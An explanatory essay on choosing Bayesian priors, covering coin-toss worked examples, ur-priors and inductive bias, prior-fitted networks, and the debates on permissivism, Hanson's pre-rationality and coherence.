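# Choosing a prior for an AI system's predictions: whether a true prior exists and whether a prior can be changed

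## What a prior does in a prediction

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner, such as a statistician, an idealised agent or a computer program, gives to hypotheses before taking a given body of data into account. Predictions need a prior as well as data because any finite run of observations fits many hypotheses that disagree about the next one. The prior sets how much each hypothesis counts at the start. The approach is named after Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763. Pierre-Simon Laplace later turned it into a general method of forecasting.

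Writers on priors disagree mainly about whether there is a true prior and whether a prior can be changed. If there is a true prior, a reasoner who starts from any other has made a mistake. If a prior can't be changed, it is the fixed starting point for every other change of mind. Some of this disagreement is real, but some arises because writers use "prior" to mean several different things. The arithmetic of a simple case helps to distinguish these meanings.

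### Bayes' rule and the next toss

A coin has landed heads 9 times in 10. How probable is heads on the next toss? Suppose, to begin with, that there are only two hypotheses: the coin is fair, or it has a 90% chance of heads on every toss. Bayes' rule gives the weight of a hypothesis H once the data D are in:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior. P(D | H) is the likelihood, the probability the hypothesis gives to the data. P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the new weights, called the posterior, add to one. Statisticians and philosophers call this way of updating "conditioning".

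A fair coin produces the exact sequence of ten tosses with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. The biased coin produces it with probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, about forty times as much. Someone who began with even odds between the two hypotheses is now 97.5% sure that the coin is biased. Someone who began 99% sure that it was fair now sees only a 29% chance that it is biased.

To get from there to a forecast, each of them averages the hypotheses' own forecasts, using the posterior as weights:

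P(next toss | D) = sum over H of P(next toss | H) × P(H | D)

The result is the predictive distribution, which both forecasters can compute without deciding which hypothesis is true. The probability of heads is 0.89 for one forecaster and 0.61 for the other. Both saw the same tosses and calculated correctly, so the difference comes entirely from their priors.

A real coin's chance of heads, θ, can be any value from 0 to 1, not just one of two. Bayes assumed a uniform prior over θ, which modern statisticians write as Beta(1,1). The likelihood of the ten tosses is θ⁹(1 − θ), so the posterior density is 110 θ⁹(1 − θ) and its mean is 10/12, or 0.83. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives Laplace's general formula: after h heads in n tosses, the probability of another head is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace applied it to the sunrise. He believed that the sun had risen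 every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the chance of it not rising the next day was 1 in 1,826,215.

The uniform prior belongs to the Beta(a, b) family, whose densities are proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. With any prior in this family, the predictive probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + a)/(n + a + b), so a and b act like counts of heads and tails already observed. Beta(50, 50) suits someone who thinks most coins are nearly fair, since it puts about 95% of its probability on values of θ between 0.4 and 0.6. After 9 heads in 10 tosses, it gives a predictive probability of 59/110, or about 0.54.

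A third forecaster is certain that the coin is fair. This prior gives zero probability to every value of θ other than 1/2. Bayes' rule multiplies each zero by a likelihood, so those probabilities stay at zero and the forecast stays at 1/2 forever. The prior's support (the set of hypotheses to which it gives more than zero probability) contains only θ = 1/2.

| Prior | Before any toss | After 9 heads in 10 | After 900 heads in 1,000 |
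|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1,1) | 1/2 | 10/12 ≈ 0.83 | 901/1,002 ≈ 0.90 |
| Nearly fair, Beta(50,50) | 1/2 | 59/110 ≈ 0.54 | 950/1,100 ≈ 0.86 |
| Certainly fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two Beta forecasters start with the same prediction. Their predictions differ by 0.30 after ten tosses and are within 0.04 of each other after a thousand. More data makes a strong opinion matter less, but it does not change an opinion held with probability one, so the certain forecaster's prediction never converges with theirs.

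### The prior as a way of learning

All three priors give heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, but they differ in what they imply about later tosses given earlier ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inductive Bias* (2007) illustrates this with an urn of ten red and white balls, drawn without replacement. If the urn is known to hold five of each, the chance of drawing red starts at 1/2 and falls to 2/7 after three red balls. If instead somebody filled it by picking a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and using that as each ball's chance of being red, the chance also starts at 1/2 but rises to 4/5 after the same three draws.

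For this reason it is often clearer to think of a prior as covering whole sequences of observations. A Bayesian does not make up her mind after seeing the evidence, because her policy for responding to it is already in the prior, which Neth (2026) describes in *Gruesome predictions* as somehow alien. For example, giving each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses the same probability amounts to being certain that the coin is fair, even though it looks like the most open-minded choice. It makes every toss independent of the others, so the first nine give no information about the tenth. In Neth's own example, which uses green and blue emeralds, the same kind of prior leaves the probability that the hundredth emerald is green at 1/2 after 99 green ones in a row. Spreading the probability equally over the possible *numbers* of heads, from none to ten, is also called uniform, but it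 gives the Beta(1,1) prior, under which predictions adjust quickly to the observed tosses.

Any rule that turns past tosses into a probability for the next one also determines a prior over sequences, because a sequence's probability is the product of the probabilities the rule assigns to each toss in turn. Laplace's rule assigns heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss and 2/3 on the second if the first was heads, so two heads in a row have a probability of 1/3, compared with 1/4 for independent fair tosses.

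Yudkowsky drew a conclusion from this picture in a comment under his essay: "Priors don't update. That's why they're called 'priors'." On his account, the probability of the next observation changes as evidence arrives, while the prior over sequences determines those changes and is itself fixed. This holds even for an AI system that rewrites its own code, because the rewriting is another response to observations and the prior over sequences already includes it. He is right about the mathematical object, since looking up one row of a table does not alter the table. But this leaves open whether a real agent has such a table, and whether it could come to have a different one.

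### Four things called "the prior"

In the narrowest sense, a prior is whatever someone believed just before receiving a given piece of data. After 9 heads in 10 tosses, the forecaster who began with the uniform prior, Beta(1,1), has the posterior Beta(10,2), which is her prior for the eleventh toss. If that toss lands heads, her forecast moves to 11/13, the same as if she had updated Beta(1,1) on all eleven tosses at once. Her beliefs have now changed twice, but what she believed before the eleventh toss is a fact about the past and has not changed. Ye, in *It Can Be Rational to Change Priors*, says that priors in this sense "cannot intelligibly change".

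Ye contrasts this with a hypothetical function that represents a person's standards of evidence, which philosophers call an ur-prior. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* sets out an updating rule for each. Ordinary conditioning conditions a person's earlier beliefs on what she has learned since. The other rule conditions the ur-prior on her total evidence each time. The two rules agree as long as nobody makes a mistake. But suppose our forecaster muddles her records after the tenth toss and adopts the beliefs appropriate to one head and nine tails. The next toss lands heads. If she conditions her mistaken beliefs on that toss, the error carries forward and she gets a probability of 3/13 for another head. If she conditions the ur-prior on the actual results of all eleven tosses, she gets 11/13.

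Philosophers disagree about what an ur-prior is. Meacham lists three readings: a person's actual initial beliefs, any function that stands in the right relation to her beliefs and evidence over time, or her evidential standards. The first reading is the most concrete, but on some accounts of evidence, a person has evidence from the moment she exists, so she never had beliefs that were unaffected by it.

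Statisticians often use "prior" to mean just the part of a model that an analyst writes down alongside the likelihood. Gelman (2012), in *what is a prior distribution*, says this need not be anyone's belief. His example is a bathroom scale whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 kg. An analyst can give the person's true weight a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10,000 kg. Nobody believes this prior, since it puts half the probability on negative weights, but it does no harm, because it shifts a reading of 70 kg by less than a hundredth of a milligram. Gelman thinks a prior may equally come from belief, convention, a literature review or a wish for robust results. Bill Jefferys, whose remarks had prompted the post, replied that such examples work only because the data outweigh the prior, and that analysts should include reliable information that would change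 the answer. The coin example supports him, because the predictions from Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) still differ widely after ten tosses. An analyst who knows how the mint makes its coins would be foolish to choose Beta(1,1) for its easy formula.

Finally, there is inductive bias, a term from machine learning. Gordon and Desjardins use Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, under which a bias is anything, apart from strict agreement with the examples, that leads a learning system to choose one generalisation over another. It does not have to be a probability distribution or be intentional. For example, a program that always predicts whichever outcome has been more common so far has an inductive bias, even if its author knows nothing about Bayesian methods. Yudkowsky proposed equating inductive bias with a prior over sequences. This applies directly to a program that outputs probabilities for the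 next observation, but less directly to one that outputs only a guess.

### Where these sit in an AI system

In a conventional Bayesian program, the developer codes the prior as an explicit distribution. The prior is harder to identify in a neural network, and prior-data fitted networks are an easy example to follow. *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes how these networks learn to make Bayesian predictions by training only on artificial data. The developer writes a program that generates datasets. For the coin, it would draw a value of θ from Beta(1,1), toss the coin eleven times and hide the last toss. The network sees the first ten tosses and outputs a probability for the hidden one. Training adjusts the network to reduce its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result.

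The predictive distribution under the generator's prior gives the lowest expected log loss. A perfectly trained network that is given 9 heads in 10 flips would therefore predict heads on the next flip with probability 10/12, without explicitly applying Bayes' rule. If the generator had drawn θ from Beta(50,50), the network would predict 59/110. Working systems have much richer generators. TabPFN, a network that predicts entries in tables, was trained on data from randomly drawn causal graphs. *TabClustPFN* (2026) gives the total as about 130 million synthetic datasets. The network's weights stay fixed after training, and it takes in real data only as input.

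The generator here is a prior in Gelman's sense, a part of a model that someone wrote. The training procedure adds an inductive bias, since the architecture and optimisation method affect how close the network comes to the intended distribution and how it handles data unlike anything the generator produces. Before it reads any input, the trained network is the closest thing in the system to an ur-prior, because its weights already determine a forecast for every dataset a user might supply. Once it has read ten tosses, its forecast for the eleventh corresponds to the belief held just before a new datum arrives. The comparison with an ur-prior is loose, because an imperfectly trained network's forecasts may not all follow from conditioning a single distribution.

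Nobody writes a coin generator to train a general-purpose language model, but the trained model still has a prior when it is given a prompt. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that this prior is often biased.

### What it would mean for a prior to be true, or to change

The rules of probability give no reason to prefer one of the three forecasters over the others. Hutter writes that the axioms allow us to compute posteriors from priors but are "mute about how to choose the prior". In *Testing for Priors*, Lopez-Wild defines the Problem of the Priors as the question of what norms, if any, favour one prior over another. Subjective Bayesians answer that coherence is the only requirement. Objective Bayesians hold that there are further norms, so two people with the same information ought to assign the same probabilities.

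That argument is about ur-priors, or standards of evidence. The question of truth looks different for a prior in a statistical model. Suppose a mint makes coins whose biases really are distributed as Beta(50,50). Of the coins that land heads in 9 of 10 tosses, 59/110 will land heads on the next toss, and an analyst who chose Beta(50,50) as a prior has matched a fact about the mint. There is no comparable population for a person's general standards of evidence to match. An inductive bias seems better described as suited or unsuited to its environment, although Yudkowsky calls inductive biases true or false, like other beliefs.

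Whether a prior can be changed also depends on which kind of prior is meant. An analyst can replace Beta(1,1) with Beta(50,50) by editing a line of code, and a developer can alter an inductive bias by retraining the network on different data. But the belief held before the eleventh toss can no longer be changed. Whether the ur-prior can change is disputed. Ye thinks that it can and that changing it is sometimes rational, contrary to a widely held norm against changing beliefs without new evidence. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that any such change, if it follows from what the agent has observed, was part of a larger prior all along.

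## What could make a prior the true one

A prior about the coins from one mint can match a real frequency among those coins. There is only one universe, so a prior about whether it is infinite has no frequency to match. If a prior like that, or a person's general standards of evidence, can be true, something other than a frequency must make it true.

One candidate is the prior that gives probability 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. Someone with this prior would never make a bad forecast. But *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors*, a post on a philosophy blog, argues that this standard confuses rationality with knowledge. People with access to Wikipedia know far more than the ancient Greeks did without being much more rational. And a forecaster who was certain before ten coin tosses that only the fourth would land tails, and was right, would have a perfect record, but most people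 would call it luck.

The post then considers the proposal that a rational prior gives high probability to whatever holds both in the actual world and in possible worlds close to it. Spacetime is a counterexample. Its geometry is non-Euclidean, and this is also true in close worlds, because a Euclidean spacetime would need different laws of physics. Yet it would be irrational to be sure of the geometry without any evidence. The proposal also fails if the Moon landings turn out to have been a hoax, because people who believed in the hoax on the evidence we have now would be right, but still irrational.

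The author ends up using our own priors to judge what could easily have been otherwise, so a rational prior is one that agrees with ours. When a reader pressed the author on this, the author called the position peculiar and did not know how to improve on it.

### One right answer for each state of information

The physicist Edwin Jaynes held that the right prior depends on a person's information rather than on the facts. His criterion, which Lopez-Wild quotes, was that two problems with the same prior information should get the same prior probabilities. He thought science needed priors that did not depend on the user's personality. If two people have the same information about a coin but give different chances of heads, the difference can't come from what they know about the coin.

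A probability therefore depends on a person's information, but that person can't pick it at will. Yudkowsky's essay *Probability is Subjectively Objective* (2008) gives the example of a coin you have tossed and covered. You give heads a probability of 1/2, while a friend who caught a partial glimpse gives it 0.6. Both of you can be right, because you have different information. Jaynes advised always writing P(A | I) rather than P(A), where I is the background information, so that nobody forgets what the probability depends on.

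But Bayes' rule does not supply the number. Asking how probable I is requires another prior, and Yudkowsky sees no way to trace this back to a mind that starts from nothing. Jaynes therefore needed further rules for turning information into probabilities, such as maximum entropy. Philosophers have mostly argued about the more general question of whether a body of evidence always makes exactly one opinion rational.

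Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, uses the name Uniqueness for the view that, given the evidence, only one attitude to any proposition is rational. Permissivists reject Uniqueness. After seeing the same ten tosses, the forecasters who began with Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) put the probability of heads at 0.83 and 0.54. If neither of them knew anything else about coins, Uniqueness implies that at least one was irrational. A permissivist can hold that both were rational. Ye (2019) lists the differences that permissivists usually cite to explain such cases, including people's standards of evidence, background beliefs, practical stakes and goals.

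Schoenfield defends permissivism with the example of palaeontologists, who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. It would be odd to conclude that everyone outside one camp is irrational. The philosopher Alvin Goldman points out that two people rarely share all their evidence, because their experiences differ. Schoenfield replies that the evidence about dinosaurs is mostly in books and papers, which specialists share. If the rest of their experience also counted as relevant, it would no longer be clear that a palaeontologist has more relevant evidence than a philosopher who has had more experiences unrelated to dinosaurs.

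Her other argument is that Uniqueness seems to require too much precision. There would have to be one correct degree of confidence, to every decimal place, that there are more than 300 elephants, and an exact number of black ravens, say 28 and not 27, that would justify believing that all ravens are black. Rudolf Carnap looked for principles that would fix such numbers and did not succeed, so a defender of Uniqueness may have to treat them as brute facts. In the coin example, the forecaster with Beta(1,1) needs to see 18 heads in a row from the start to become 95% sure of heads on the next toss, while the forecaster with Beta(50,50) needs 900. It is hard to think of a general principle of reasoning that would determine which number is right.

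The best-known argument on the other side comes from Roger White, who thinks permissivism makes belief arbitrary. Suppose a juror learns that her evidence permits her to believe the defendant is guilty and equally permits her to believe he is innocent. She could weigh the evidence for a week or take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. Either way, she ends up with a belief the evidence permits. White thinks weighing the evidence would then give her no better chance of reaching the truth than taking the pill.

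Schoenfield answers that the juror has standards of evidence, which for a Bayesian are her prior and conditional probabilities, and that she believes these standards lead to the truth. She therefore thinks that careful thought probably won't mislead her, while the pill has an even chance of doing so. Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec make a related reply. They imagine a room of ten people who have the same evidence but reason in different ways. On every question, nine reach the right answer and one reaches the wrong one, and nobody can predict who will be wrong. Each person's reasoning is right 90% of the time, which is much better than a random pill, even though rational people in the room disagree.

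The people in that room can rely on a track record, but an ur-prior has none, or at least none that a person could interpret without using the ur-prior. The juror's confidence in her standards comes from those same standards, and a juror with opposite ones can be just as confident in his. Simpson, in *Permissivism and the arbitrariness objection*, also finds Schoenfield's reply inadequate, although he thinks a different reply based on standards can succeed.

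More recent objections to permissivism concern what judgements of rationality are for. *Permissive metaepistemology* describes the objection that only Uniqueness properly explains why we plan to be rational and defer to people who are. You have an obvious reason to adopt a well-informed person's opinion if it is the only rational response to her evidence, but it is less clear why you should adopt hers in particular if it is one of several permitted responses. The paper develops two permissivist accounts to answer this objection.

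The outcome of this debate may not matter much. Schoenfield, in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, suggests that on some views the disagreement is close to merely verbal. The coin example makes this plausible, because both sides can agree on what each forecaster should predict given her starting point. They disagree over whether to call one of the starting points the rational one, and neither side has a procedure for identifying it.

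### A prior that survives knowledge of its origin

Schoenfield became interested in permissivism through a religious friend, who was troubled by the thought that she would have believed something else if she had grown up elsewhere. Schoenfield concludes that this discovery need not weaken a belief if the evidence permitted either view. The economist Robin Hanson (2006) comes close to the opposite conclusion in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, arguing that people who know where their priors came from can seldom justify differences between them.

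Economists usually model a group of Bayesians with a set of possible states of the world, a prior for each agent and a description of what each agent learns over time. In such a model everyone knows everyone's prior, so no agent can be uncertain about how she came to have hers. Hanson enlarges the model so that a state includes both what the world is like and which priors the agents have. He then imagines, for each agent, a "pre-agent" who does not yet know which priors the agents will have. The pre-agent's probabilities, called the agent's pre-prior, represent what the agent considers reasonable to believe about the genetic, cultural or other process that produced everyone's priors.

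Hanson's pre-rationality condition links the two:

qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

Here E is any ordinary event, p₁ to pₙ are the priors that nature assigns to the n agents, and qᵢ is the pre-prior of agent i. If agent i's pre-agent learned which priors everyone had received, its probability for E would have to equal the probability of E under pᵢ. This must hold for every assignment nature could have made, including those in which agent i received a different prior.

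Suppose one of two siblings, Ann and Bob, will inherit a gene for optimism and the other a gene for pessimism, with equal chances. The optimist will give a good harvest next year a probability of 0.6, and the pessimist will give it 0.4. To be pre-rational, Ann needs a pre-prior that gives a good harvest a probability of 0.6 if she gets the optimism gene and 0.4 if Bob does. By Bayes' rule, she must then think she had a 60% chance of inheriting optimism if the harvest will be good and a 40% chance if it will be bad. But under Mendel's laws, the chance is 50% in both cases. If Ann accepts those laws, the gene is no evidence about the harvest, so her pre-prior must give a good harvest the same probability whoever gets the optimism gene. She can then be pre-rational only if her prior would have been the same with either gene.

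Bob is in the same position. Hanson proves that if an agent thinks an event is equally likely whether or not nature had swapped her prior with someone else's, the two priors must give that event the same probability. The proof needs only one person's beliefs to be consistent and does not assume that Ann and Bob share a pre-prior. It also allows the pre-agent to know background facts, such as the laws of genetics, that real people learn only during their lives.

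Hanson's main example is a pair of astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. To keep his opinion, each must believe that the process that gave him his prior was sensitive to the size of the universe, and that his colleague's prior is connected with that size only through a correlation with his own. Nothing in genetics or in the way children copy adults supports these beliefs. One astronomer might be better at extracting information from what he hears, but Hanson would count that as a difference in information, not in priors. So if the astronomers agree well enough about the origins of their priors, they must have the same prior.

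Requiring people to be pre-rational would rule out much disagreement, but it does not identify a true prior. If everyone had the same prior and could not have had a different one, they would all be pre-rational even if that prior fitted the world badly. Hanson allows that a prior may depend on attitudes that are average for the species, and the average could be wrong.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, found a case in which Hanson's condition is hard to apply. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether an AI will give heads on a second coin a probability of 0.6 or 0.4. The AI starts with 0.6 and learns how the programmer chose. Since the tosses are independent, the AI isn't pre-rational, yet it has broken no law of probability. If it tries to correct itself by working out what its pre-prior implies for an AI that received 0.6, it gets 0.6 again. From its point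 of view, the wrong prior is the one it would have received if the first coin had landed the other way. Both versions would satisfy the condition if they used the same number, but the condition doesn't determine which number. In *Reflections on Prerationality*, Dai suggests that the two possible AIs might settle on 0.5. Their situations mirror each other, so each can infer that if it moved to 0.5 the other would too, and no other number has this symmetry.

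A case from the discussion of Dai's example lacks this symmetry. Riana wins an AI construction kit in a lottery and builds an AI that gives every later ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. If Sally had won the kit, she would have built an AI that gave her own next ticket a 1 in 10 chance, because she is superstitious. It seems reasonable for Riana's AI to regard Sally's as mistaken. Hanson accepted that an agent who reasons this way is not pre-rational by his definition. He said he wanted to show that people who all agree that none of them is crazy cannot have different priors. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* gives an example that supports his view better, in which a drunk programmer sets an AI's general level of optimism somewhere between −100 and +100. Few people would want the AI to keep that setting after learning how it was chosen.

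Dai also thinks the argument proves too much. If Ann should treat her prior as information about how nature made her, by the same reasoning she should treat her values that way. All the people she might have been would then need the same values, which he considers absurd. Hanson answers that beliefs are about the world and values are about the person, so it is reasonable for values, but not beliefs, to vary when only the person does. Dai doubts that the line falls exactly between probabilities and values.

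The alignment researcher Abram Demski, in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the coin-toss AI's position. But he objects that no actual agent has a pre-prior, so it isn't obvious why a rule about pre-priors should persuade an actual agent of anything. He would prefer a condition on ordinary priors that made agents correct themselves when they learned the relevant facts. For example, if cosmic rays occasionally altered a robot's stored beliefs, its designers could give it a prior under which evidence of a hit on a memory cell led it to repair the belief stored there. Demski does not know what general form such a prior would take.

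Hanson replied that nobody should expect a complete recipe for becoming rational from any starting point, and that he was only adding one constraint to a list. Demski meant something narrower, since Dai's AI is already rational by the usual standards. He compared Hanson's paper to the one in which John Nash first proposed an equilibrium in game theory. Nash did not have to explain how players would reach the equilibrium, but later difficulties in explaining this counted against the idea.

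Hanson's argument would probably lead people to average their opinions in some way, and commenters under Demski's post disputed whether averaging helps. One of them imagined that everyone sets the probability of each proposition at birth by rolling a die and dividing by ten. The average is 0.35, and it is hard to see why anyone should prefer that to their own roll. Another replied that averaging still reduces the expected squared error. The reduction equals the variance of the rolls, about 0.03, whether the proposition is true or false. For a true proposition, the expected squared error falls from 0.45 to 0.42. Averaging is a modest improvement because it removes the part of a prior that came from chance, but it doesn't remove any error that everybody shares.

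### The prior as a fact about the agent

A prior might also be true in the sense of being the agent's real one. In a 2010 exchange on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, one participant compared an agent's prior to the mass of an electron. Physicists' estimates of the mass can be more or less accurate, but it makes no sense to call the mass itself accurate. On this view, people can be wrong about what their prior is, but the prior is a fixed part of the ideal procedure by which they make decisions, so they can approximate it but not choose it. An agent with a supposedly worse prior could not recognise a better one, because it would have only its own prior to judge with.

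The participant on the other side replied that a sighted person sees better than a blind person, even though the blind person can't recognise this by sight. She added that people can inspect their priors and find ones they expect to do better. She distinguished the prior she would have had without reflection, the ideal prior she would like to follow, and the imperfect one she manages to use. Her opponent answered that the ideal prior was then her real one, and the one in use was only a tool.

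Unlike an electron's mass, a prior is about things outside the agent, to which it gives probabilities. It can therefore be a fact about the agent and still fit the world badly. Similarly, a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high responds to heat in a fixed way that anybody can discover, but its readings are still wrong.

The claim about recognising a better prior is stronger. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.6 expects an average log loss of 0.673 per toss from her own forecast, 0.693 from a forecast of 0.5 and 0.754 from a forecast of 0.4. The same is true of any other probability, so a perfectly consistent agent always expects her own forecasts to do at least as well as a rival's based on the same evidence. Humans aren't perfectly consistent. A person may notice that two of her opinions conflict and revise one of them, which will look to her like finding a better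 prior. An opponent could describe it as finding out what her prior had been. But the second participant admitted that reflection doesn't guarantee a better prior, because some priors are too poor for the agent to notice their flaws.

People often do not know what their priors are. Lopez-Wild gives the example of a statistician who wants to estimate a distribution over the real numbers that could have any shape. A prior over all such distributions generally needs infinitely many parameters, and nobody has opinions about all of them. Statisticians usually fill in the rest with a convenient formula, so their priors only partly represent their beliefs.

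Lopez-Wild proposes a method that starts from what a person would be surprised to see. He imagines a student who has to test some irregular foreign coins made of an unfamiliar material. She can't write down a prior, but she can say that a strict alternation of heads and tails or an unbroken run of heads would be odd. First, she specifies a procedure that lists longer and longer openings of sequences that strike her as abnormal. This produces sets of sequences U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, each inside the one before. Next, she finds all the priors that give Uₙ a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ for every n. Finally, she picks the one that best represents her beliefs.

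The limit of 1/2ⁿ comes from Per Martin-Löf's definition of a random sequence. Lopez-Wild proves that at least one computable prior always meets it. One such prior assigns U₁ a probability of zero and divides the probability equally wherever a sequence outside U₁ could continue in two ways. He also proves that a computer could eliminate unsuitable priors one by one as the list of surprises grew, but could not in general confirm that a remaining prior was suitable.

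Suppose that only an endless run of heads would astonish the student, and let Uₙ contain the sequences that begin with 2ⁿ heads. A prior that gives even a 1% chance to a two-headed coin fails, because the probability of Uₙ never falls below 1%. Beta(1,1) passes, since it gives m heads in a row a probability of 1/(m + 1). Beta(50,50) and certainty that the coin is fair also pass, even though the forecasts of these three priors differed widely after 9 heads in 10 tosses. Longer lists of surprises would do little to separate Beta(1,1) from Beta(50,50), because the density of Beta(50,50) is never more than eight times that of Beta(1,1). Beta(50,50) therefore passes any list that Beta(1,1) passes, once the student drops the first three sets.

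Lopez-Wild accepts that subjective and objective Bayesians will still argue over the final choice. A student who can't decide may take a weighted mixture of the remaining priors. He proves that someone who held any one of them would expect the mixture's forecasts to eventually agree with their own as data accumulate, but the choice still matters after ten tosses. The method can also describe the student's beliefs exactly even when those beliefs are foolish.

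### How real a world is, or how much it matters

Jaynes's approach assumes that the numbers in a prior measure something that information can determine. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai asks what they could measure when the hypotheses are whole histories of the world and nobody has yet observed anything. He gives four interpretations and finds an arbitrary element in each.

The most familiar answer is that only one possible world is real and probabilities are beliefs about which one. But it seems arbitrary that this world should be real, and since most possible worlds have no life in them, we would have to be very lucky to exist. We also have no information about whatever process made one world real, so we have nothing to base the probabilities on.

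Alternatively, all possible worlds are real and the probabilities are beliefs about which one I am in. Before making any observations, I have no reason to favour one world over another. But I can't give them all the same probability, because equal probabilities for infinitely many worlds can't add up to one.

Or perhaps worlds can be more or less real, and a world's probability is its degree of reality. Of the four views, this is the only one on which a prior could straightforwardly be true, because the probabilities would be facts about the worlds. But it seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and before observing anything, we would know no more about how reality is distributed among worlds than about how a single world might be picked. Observation would not obviously help, because we already need the probabilities to learn from it.

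On the last interpretation, all possible worlds are real and the weights measure how much a person cares about each. These weights are arbitrary too, but Dai thinks this may be less of a problem, since people may have arbitrary values. He leans towards this view for that reason, but concedes that it adds another hard problem to the many about values.

The same difficulty underlies all four. A prior from before any observation should represent total ignorance, yet any definite set of weights contains some information. Solomonoff's universal prior, for instance, depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, and Dai asks where the information in that choice came from. Evolution could have supplied it by building useful expectations into our genes, but Dai argues that we can trust those expectations only to the extent that evolution works like Bayesian updating, and then we have to ask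 about the prior that evolution began with.

A commenter objected that if probabilities only measure caring, people could choose to care only about worlds where everything turns out as they wish. Such a "wishful thinking" prior would be much more pleasant than the one scientists use. Dai replied that people don't actually have this prior. He asked whether the commenter, if convinced that all possible worlds were real, would really put all his money into lottery tickets. If not, he already cares more about simple, orderly worlds. The commenter called this a good point, but it shows only what the commenter values. It would not refute someone who did buy the tickets, because on this interpretation that person has unusual values and has made no mistake about the world.

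### Coherence and nothing more

Subjective Bayesians such as Bruno de Finetti and Dennis Lindley held that nothing makes a prior true. In 1976, Lindley wrote about being asked how he knew that he had the right prior. He replied that he did not know what "right" meant in this context, and that Bayesian theory "is about coherence, not about right or wrong". The philosopher Deborah Mayo quotes his reply in *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?*

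Coherence means that a person's probabilities fit together according to the rules of probability. Someone who gives heads 0.6 and tails 0.6 is incoherent. She would pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 on heads and another 60p for one that returns £1 on tails, spending £1.20 to get back exactly £1. No set of bets she would accept could guarantee her a loss if she gave heads 0.6 and tails 0.4, or heads 0.4 and tails 0.6, so coherence gives no reason to choose one of these over the other. In *The Distinction between Inference and Decision*, Lindley writes that the need for a prior arises from the Bayesian view's great strength, coherence, though critics often see it as the view's main weakness. On this account, coherence requires a person to have some prior, and asking for more than that is a misunderstanding.

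Henry Kyburg, a philosopher whom Mayo also quotes, described the same position and thought it damning. He argued that if I can be wrong about my prior only by making a mistake in logic, then my prior is an assumption with real consequences that no criticism or evidence can correct. He called such priors "perniciously subjective". The statistician John Nelder made a similar complaint about a later paper by Lindley. He wrote, in a comment reprinted in *Philosophy of Statistics* (2012), that "we can be coherent and wrong". For instance, statisticians combining several sets of data may coherently assume that the sets are interchangeable even when the data strongly suggest otherwise.

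In Yudkowsky's lottery example, one person gives his ticket a 90% chance of winning, and another gives the same ticket a chance of one in a hundred million. Both can be coherent, and each expects to do worse by adopting the other's number. Yudkowsky accepts that there is no neutral position from which to judge between them, but he still holds that the chance really is one in a hundred million and that the first person is wrong. He works out the chance by thinking about the lottery balls, not about what other minds might think. He uses his own prior to do this and sees nothing wrong with that, since nobody can judge with anything else.

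Lindley could accept all of this and still say that "wrong" here means only "unlike my own probabilities". Yudkowsky's answer seems closer to how people use probabilities, but it gives the optimistic ticket-holder no reason to change his mind.

### Scoring a prior after the fact

Yudkowsky adds that some other prior is better than yours, because it gives more probability to what will actually happen. You can't tell which one it is until afterwards, when you can compare them.

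Quentin Gronau and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers do this in *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively*, using an experiment that Emily Rosa designed when she was nine. Practitioners of Therapeutic Touch believe they can feel a "human energy field" around the body. Rosa sat behind a screen, tossed a coin to choose one of a practitioner's hands, and held her own hand above it. The practitioner had to say which hand she had chosen. In the first stage, 15 practitioners made 150 guesses, and 70 were right.

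Gronau and Wagenmakers compare four priors for the chance of a correct guess. A sceptic is certain that it is 1/2. A visitor from Mars thinks that every value is equally likely. A cautious believer and an optimistic one are both certain that it is above 1/2, but the optimist expects it to be around 3/4. Each prior assigns a probability to the results, and the ratio of two such probabilities is called a Bayes factor. A prior's probability for the whole sequence is the product of its successive forecasts, so comparing priors by Bayes factor is equivalent to comparing their total log loss over all 150 guesses.

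| Prior for the chance of a correct guess | Sceptic's advantage (Bayes factor) | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic: exactly 1/2 | 1 | 104.0 |
| Cautious believer: Beta(10,10), only values above 1/2 | 5.0 | 105.6 |
| Martian: Beta(1,1) | 7.1 | 105.9 |
| Optimistic believer: Beta(7,3), only values above 1/2 | 26.2 | 107.2 |

The results were about 5.3 times as probable under the cautious believer's prior as under the optimist's. Someone who started with even odds between the two priors would now give the cautious one a probability of 84%.

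Gronau and Wagenmakers offer this as a correction to Andrew Gelman and Christian Hennig, who had written that data cannot falsify a subjective prior. Gelman and Hennig reasoned that a coherent person must fix her prior before seeing the data and does not mean it as a testable claim about the data. The two positions are partly compatible. A Bayes factor compares priors, so it requires several people, or one person willing to consider several priors. It shows which prior predicted better, but not that the optimist should have held a different one. The statistician Christian Robert objected to comparing priors in this way, partly because an analyst who used the data to select a prior and then applied that prior to the same data would count the data twice. Gronau and Wagenmakers agree about the double counting, and recommend comparing the priors without using the result to select one.

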